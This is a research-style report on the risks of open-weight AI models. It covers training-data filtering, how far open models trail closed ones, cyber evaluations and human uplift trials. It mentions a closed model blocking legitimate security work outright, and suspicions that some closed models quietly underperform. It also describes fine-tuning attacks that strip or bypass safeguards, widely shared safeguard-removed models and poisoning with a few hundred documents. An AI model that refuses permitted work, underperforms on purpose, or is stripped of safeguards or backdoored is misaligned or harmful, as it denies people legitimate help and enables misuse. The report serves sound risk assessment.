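Open models often lack specialist facts, and *JFinBench* shows how much this can matter for ordinary professional work. Sugiura and colleagues gave 12 models 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Without tools, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4% and the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8%. On the tax accountants' exam, they scored 48.1% and 79.4%. Most errors came from missing knowledge, and calculation mistakes were rare.

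When the models could use a command line and the web, they looked up much of what they lacked, and the 12-point gap shrank to about 4 without any change to the weights. For facts that are written down somewhere, then, letting the model look them up is a good substitute for training them in, and it is easier to keep up to date when the tax rules change. The remaining 4 points suggest that it is not a complete substitute.

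The best evidence on how hard it is to train knowledge into a model afterwards comes from researchers who were trying to make it hard. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except that some never saw text on certain biology topics. Their filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The strict version discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version, used in the final stage, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could keep harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

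They then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous biology without containing it. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing would give 25%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss overall in common sense or in general knowledge outside biology.

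O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They tried both full fine-tuning and adapters. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often sooner. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best of those safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was not meant as an attack, also didn't restore the knowledge, but it soon disabled the comparison safeguards.

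Such an attack takes about 17 hours on two H200s, which costs roughly $160 at Sarı's median rental price. The team acknowledges that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. The training text is the expensive part. The collection their documents came from, together with its test questions, cost its developers over $200,000 to create, and that material was chosen to be fairly harmless. Wallace and colleagues, working from the attacker's side, also found data an obstacle, since some of their biology datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have. On present evidence, specialist data limits this kind of modification more than GPU time does. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

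However, filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant passage in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered ones. A further safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence the team tested.

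O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, the person could have found it too, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for simple facts but weaker for a strong model that can combine many sources. The tests on biomedical studies described earlier showed how much such models gain from data and tools. Results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that was never trained to follow instructions can't show whether the argument holds for stronger models, or whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from the harmless text it was trained on.

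OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets, yet the model knew about as much biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The most likely reason is that the remaining text was still plenty to learn biology from. *Open Technical Problems* also concludes that results depend on how a developer filters, and adds that companies rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods. It reports that filtering whole fields of science seems to hold up better than filtering narrow topics. It is unclear how to handle subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

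Filtering training data works for limiting what a model knows, but much less well for limiting how it behaves. Models that other researchers trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic afterwards. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public.

| What the modifier wants | What it takes | Best evidence on the result |
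|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | Few examples, often tens of dollars | Reliable, sometimes with side effects elsewhere |
| More of a skill the model has | Specialist tasks to practise on, and up to millions of dollars | Small gains for gpt-oss, within the margin of error in hacking |
| Knowledge it lacks, trained in | About $160 of computing and costly data | Limited after 300 million tokens, on small models |
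| Knowledge it lacks, supplied in the prompt | The right document | Works well, even on filtered models |

### One modifier and many users

Most people who download a model could not do any of this training themselves, and many would have no reason to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about removing safeguards, and says the concern is highly motivated malicious users. That fairly describes who modifies models, but not who uses the modified ones. Once one skilled person publishes a modified model, people without that skill can use it too.

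The cost per user also falls as more people use the modified model. A $1,600 job on Kimi K3.1 Pro comes to $1.60 each if 1,000 people use the result, and a million-dollar effort like the one OpenAI simulated would come to $100 each among 10,000 users. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning* page offers the finished weights for download, and Tinker exports adapters in a standard format that common serving engines accept. Someone who already has the original 70-billion-parameter model needs only the half-gigabyte adapter to get the modified one.

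People already share modified models in large numbers. *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and describes models that are modified and republished several times, often in different countries. Legitimate users also benefit, because one university group can adapt a model to a neglected language or a medical specialty and share it with every clinic or school that wants it.

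For modifications that people are willing to publish, the skill that matters is that of the most skilled publisher. This weakens any argument that a release is safe because the average user lacks the skill to change the model. The average user's skill still matters for everything that comes afterwards, including setting the task, finding the data and noticing when the answer is wrong.

People's willingness to publish a modified model probably depends on the kind of change. A cheap change to behaviour appeals to many people and earns its maker some credit. A group that has spent a million dollars improving a model at hacking has good reason to keep it private, and a state agency is unlikely to publish its version. So redistribution should spread changes in behaviour much more widely than rare skills, although a single leak or donation would break that pattern.

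Anyone who downloads a modified model also has to trust whoever modified it. The model can carry hidden faults, and its page on a public library may say little about who made it or how. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce unwanted output in response to particular prompts. A hospital that saves money by using a stranger's medical version of a model also takes on this risk.

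Finally, each user must still run the modified copy or pay someone to do so. Once a modifier has merged an adapter into the weights, the modified model needs the same memory and runs at the same speed as the original. A modified 35-billion-parameter model therefore works on the same gaming laptop, at no extra cost and with no company involved. For models of that size, sharing modified copies removes nearly every obstacle to modification.

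Hosts save customers money mainly by having them share one copy of a model. With the largest models, that copy is normally the developer's version, so users of a modified copy lose the saving. Together AI's *Pricing* page lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 if cached, and $10 per million output tokens. Under the earlier assumptions, an agent project with 10 million output tokens would cost about $390. Running a customer's own adapter on the same model through Tinker costs $6, $1.20 and $25, or about $1,680 for the same project. Huynh notes that these rates suit testing more than regular use.

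Some hosts can attach a customer's adapter to a shared copy of certain models, but Together AI usually runs a modified model on a dedicated machine, which it bills by the minute until the customer shuts it down. A user who wants no host involved needs at least eight B300s, which rent for about $75 an hour in total. An operator could rent one such cluster and sell access to many people, which would lower the price per user. Investigators could start with that operator's cloud account, its payment record or the service itself, which customers must be able to find.

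## How far open models trail closed ones

People who can use a closed model gain little from the release of an open model that is worse at their task, unless the open model is cheaper, more private or easier to adapt. The gain is larger for people that closed services refuse, monitor, price out or cannot reach. If open models trail by four months, these people get in December roughly what users of closed models had in August.

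*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports that open models narrowly trailed the best closed ones at finding security flaws. They ran eight models in the same scaffold on Fider, a small web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws, and counted how many each model rediscovered. One small application is weak evidence for a general claim. Their security company, Hacktron, does legitimate work but tests open models because Anthropic's Claude Fable blocks security work outright. They also suspect that some closed models quietly perform worse on it.

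### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model to all the known results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so an AI model can get a score without a result on every benchmark.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2023 open models had taken about three months on average to match the best score of any model (3.5 in the detailed analysis, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The best open score averaged 7 points below the best overall score, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag varied a lot. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in 2024.

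Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January 1 to May 28, 2026, with a finer method, and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher.

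Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and its measured lag depends on which rule is used. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error are several points wide, so the looser rule can treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which shortens the lag.

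The rise from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of the October estimate, so it is not good evidence that open models fell further behind.

### Estimates since Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out after Epoch's May analysis, and estimates of its lag range from about six weeks to six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from the first results. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because the other index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind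 GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Another commentator, thezvi, put the lag at four months or more in *On Kimi K3*, with a median guess of six.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports Mozilla's September 2026 estimate of the gap as about 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's.

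The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026, Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. He then counts the days between an open model's release and the earlier release of a closed model that scored at least as well. Most open models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1.

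An open model's lag behind closed models is shortest on the day it is released. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on Raschka's index, 93 days after a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch's daily average includes the days between open releases, so it should be longer than a lag measured on release day.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, asked how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new "era". They found that an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but that trend is based on three eras and depends on which models are chosen. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on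 their tests. They also report that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, yet their staff still prefer Fable for daily work. This is partly because of Anthropic's software around the model and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

### Tests that developers could not practise for

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark more than its general ability by training it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. To check for this, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) included questions that developers had not seen when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing any results. DeepSeek's own figures suggested the model was about two months behind the best closed models. CAISI found it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

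| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The gaps are much larger on the private tests. Practising on public benchmarks is a likely cause, but difficulty also matters, because a test can't show much difference between models that all score about 90%. A large gap can also appear on a hard public test. On one set of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

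CAISI's overall scores use a simple form of the same statistics as the ECI:

P(model solves task) = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

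In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored 42% on PortBench, far below even Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the weights on its own rented processors and first reproduced some of Z.ai's results, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the low score.

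| Source | Open model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fixed Artificial Analysis index | 2.1 months at release |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Kimi K3 | Fixed Artificial Analysis index | 3.1 months at release |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
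| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Best available by September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and private tests | About 8 months |

Indices of public benchmarks show the shortest lags, and suites that include private tests show the longest. Someone choosing a model for ordinary work should probably expect a lag nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

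### The lag on one graphics card

All these figures describe the best open model of any size, which few people can run themselves. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card. With 4-bit weights, 8,000 tokens of context and some overhead, the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The best open models within that limit matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

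The estimate left out models stored partly in the computer's main memory, which FreeToken allows. Epoch expected such models to narrow the gap modestly but run more slowly. The estimate also assumed short texts, which suits chat better than agent work.

A newer comparison, from Mozilla's report, measures the gap in points instead of months. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. The best one that fits on a single server trailed by 10 points, and the best one that fits on a single GPU trailed by 23. Someone who needs complete privacy and owns one GPU therefore faces a much larger gap than the headline four months. Someone who uses a hosting service can use the best open model immediately.

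### The UK institute's cyber study

Open models may lag by a different amount in a dangerous field than they do on general indices. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, measured the lag in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were probably the two leading open models when they came out.

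The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

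At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The other test was a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The steps run in sequence, starting from initial access, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier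 when it was new.

Together, these results give the headline lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap, and the 2026 range comes from only two models, so it is plausible but not certain that the lag has shrunk.

The open models were also cheaper:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open model |
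|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also got less far than either Opus model in the network runs, so the narrow tasks allow a fairer price comparison. On those tasks, the saving was between 2.5-fold and 45-fold.

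AISI states several limits of its study. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The network had no active defenders or security software, and setting off an alert had no consequences for the attacker. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on the 70 tasks because there were fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The study covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI warns against applying the figure to other fields.

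### Kimi K3 on the same network

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published days before Moonshot released the weights, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

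The joint team also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, control over which code the target runs, while the strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because how they had to host the model limited them to a few tests.

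The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it tested a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models first solved one in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in the hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software.

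On this network, Kimi K3 completed 11.5 fewer steps than the strongest closed model, so it added nothing for someone with unrestricted use of that model. Someone limited to open models could get six steps further on average with Kimi K3 than with GLM-5.2, released a month earlier.

The same scores show that a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the frontier moves quickly. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had arrived in April 2026 with some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

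### Whether the lag is really longer or shorter

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, as CAISI found, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, six weeks before its launch. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. These delays matter for comparing laboratories, but estimates of marginal uplift are right to leave out models that nobody outside the company can use, because they aren't alternatives for the public.

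Heavy token use can also make an open model look more capable than it is. thezvi observes that all of Kimi K3's benchmark runs used maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests.

Other factors make the lag look longer than it is. Testers usually test an open model in a standard scaffold without adapting it to the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and a hurried tester could miss that prompt. People also keep building better scaffolds for open models, and can train the models further, long after testing ends.

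Refusals matter even more for harmful tasks. CAISI and the joint team tested the strongest US models without some of the safeguards in the public versions, to find out what the models could do. CAISI recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2 on ten exploit-building tasks. For someone without special permission, the available closed model may therefore be much less useful for hacking than its score suggests, and the effective lag may be shorter or nonexistent.

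Repeated attempts can also narrow the gap when they are easy to make. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be well below or above 10%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two. As with gpt-oss, retries help someone searching source code at home more than someone attacking a live network.

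### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. The strongest hacking abilities have so far appeared first in closed models, whose developers can monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Defenders with access to those models can use them to find and fix weaknesses. On AISI's figures, an open model would match each advance four to seven months later, and anyone could then use that ability without the safeguards. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, that period would have ended between August and November.

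The argument assumes that the past lag predicts the next one. AISI measured how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models, but defenders need to know how long open models will take to reach the level of today's closed ones. AISI says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and estimated that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to June 2027. That would give defenders more time than the average lag suggests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already matched Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index in November. Either the forecast date was too late or that index scores open models too high.

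It also assumes that attackers have to wait for the open release. Some may get past a closed model's safeguards sooner, and a state agency may have a strong model of its own. These attackers have a shorter wait or none.

Defenders must also be able to use the waiting period. They need access to the strongest closed models, and then they have to fix the flaws they find and get others to install the fixes. Hacktron's complaint shows that access is not guaranteed, because safeguards that stop attackers can also block a security company. A blocked company gets little benefit from the waiting period, and the open release may be its first chance to use a model that strong.

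The wait is longer for attackers who avoid both hosts and cloud companies. Epoch estimated in 2025 that they would wait 6 to 12 months for a model of similar ability that runs on a home computer.

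## Experiments that measure uplift in people

Uplift depends on what people manage to do with a model, which benchmarks don't measure because researchers run the model themselves. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so there are only a few, and the main ones from 2026 used closed models.

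### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they want to study, such as novices without laboratory training, and randomly assign them to groups. The treatment group gets the AI model, and the control group usually has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in talent, motivation and earlier knowledge, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

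Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of a model from the qualities of the people who choose to use it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest that teams entered with or without AI assistance. About 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Luck can't explain the gap with that many teams, but more motivated or skilled teams may have been more likely to bring AI agents, and adding more teams would not correct for that.

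A randomised trial can go wrong while it runs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about control participants who use a model anyway, participants who share what they learn across groups, and companies that update a model during the trial. If control participants use AI, the measured uplift is too low.

The researchers must also choose what counts as success. Finishing a difficult project is closest to the real concern, but few novices manage it, so it yields little data. Partial steps, test scores and expert ratings of a written plan yield more data, but improving on them may not make people more likely to finish the project. Ideally, the judges don't know which group a result came from.

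### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

The hypothetical schoolteacher from earlier had a 10% chance of success with a search engine, 57% with a closed model and 60% with a newly released open one. Suppose a trial gives each tool to 100 teachers, and exactly 10, 57 and 60 of them succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

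where p is the share who succeed in a group and n is its size. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

The formula gives 50 points for the open model against the search engine, with an interval from 39 to 61, and 3 points for the open model against the closed one, with an interval from −11 to 17. The trial clearly shows that AI helps these teachers, but it can't show whether the newly released model helps them more or less than the closed model did.

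The same arithmetic gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 50-point gain takes about 11 teachers per group, and the 3-point gain takes about 4,200. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 4,200 to about 7,200.

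No published uplift trial comes near that size. When researchers report "no significant uplift", they mean that the confidence interval includes zero, but it may also include an effect large enough to worry about.

### The trials of 2024 and Llama 3

The early trials were small and tested models that are now very old. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial that compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with or without models from summer 2023. The trial found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large effect. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, in which the treatment group used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker refusals. GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers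 by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for biologists and by 0.25 points for students, but neither gain was significant.

Meta's trials of Llama 3 405B bear more directly on weight releases, because Meta was about to release the model's weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two of them. In one, pairs of people with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. All the pairs had the internet, and Meta randomly chose some to also use Llama 3, connected to web search, a library of papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans and found no significant uplift.

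In the other trial, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted one challenge using only the internet, then a second of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. Everyone used the model for the second challenge, so practice, fatigue and small differences between the challenges could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

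Meta gave its volunteers a working assistant, so these trials didn't test whether outsiders could run the model or what a modified version could do. Meta said it had also tested uplift for Llama 4 in 2025, but it published no figures. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss tested modified versions, but it scored the models themselves without running a trial with people.

### Novices in a real laboratory

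The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology comes from Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in summer 2025, each participant worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. The five tasks simulated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved no dangerous virus.

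The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available from day 28. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from about −10 to +7. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the ratio's interval allows for a rate with AI anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result.

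Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes than occurred, expecting 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is therefore good evidence against the 15-point gain the experts and forecasters predicted, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

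Several secondary results favour AI:

- On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference of 13.6 points has an interval from about −2 to 29.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was 17 points, with an interval from about 2 to 33.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.
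- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group reached 21 of them.

Leaving out people who dropped out weakens the attendance result, because it partly undoes the random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one borderline success is less surprising.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is exploratory. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and an effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely for novices using models of that generation.

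### Novices at a screen

A trial of computer-based tasks found much more uplift from models of the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, through a platform that recorded every request. The team, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, left the models' normal safeguards on.

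AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those numbers are odds ratios. The ratio of success rates is roughly 3.5, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.3. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

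The design was looser than Active Site's. Forty-seven participants, who knew how to program, received a coding task and a condition at random. The other ten answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, so each served as their own comparison. However, the results for most of the benchmarks come from these ten people. Some participants also found a few of the public benchmark questions online in full.

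AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. All participants had the published paper on which the task was based, so they did not have to search for the right source, the step where a model might have helped most. The models did not have the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. It's unclear what this is a percentage of, because it and similar percentages in the study are consistent with a total of 77, more than the number of participants. Participants who never mentioned a refusal may also have received vaguer answers without noticing.

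### Why the bench and the screen gave different answers

The difference between the laboratory and on-screen trials is unlikely to be due to chance, because their intervals for the success ratio overlap only slightly. The laboratory interval ends at 2.62 and the on-screen interval starts at about 2.4. Both trials used the same generation of models. Safeguards can't explain the difference either, since the trial that left them on found the larger effect.

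The most important difference between the on-screen tests and the laboratory trial is probably that a model can answer an on-screen question entirely by itself. On most of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models, so the people often lowered the score. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In the laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's advice and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

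Success in the lab also required completing several tasks in a row. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance on each of three independent tasks without AI and 50% with it. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial with 75 people per group would usually fail to detect that 6-point difference, even though the AI helped with every task.

Wrong advice also mattered in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It focused on one task that began with a choice a person could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original paper counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many people had requested both right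 and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed which they went on to use. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method.

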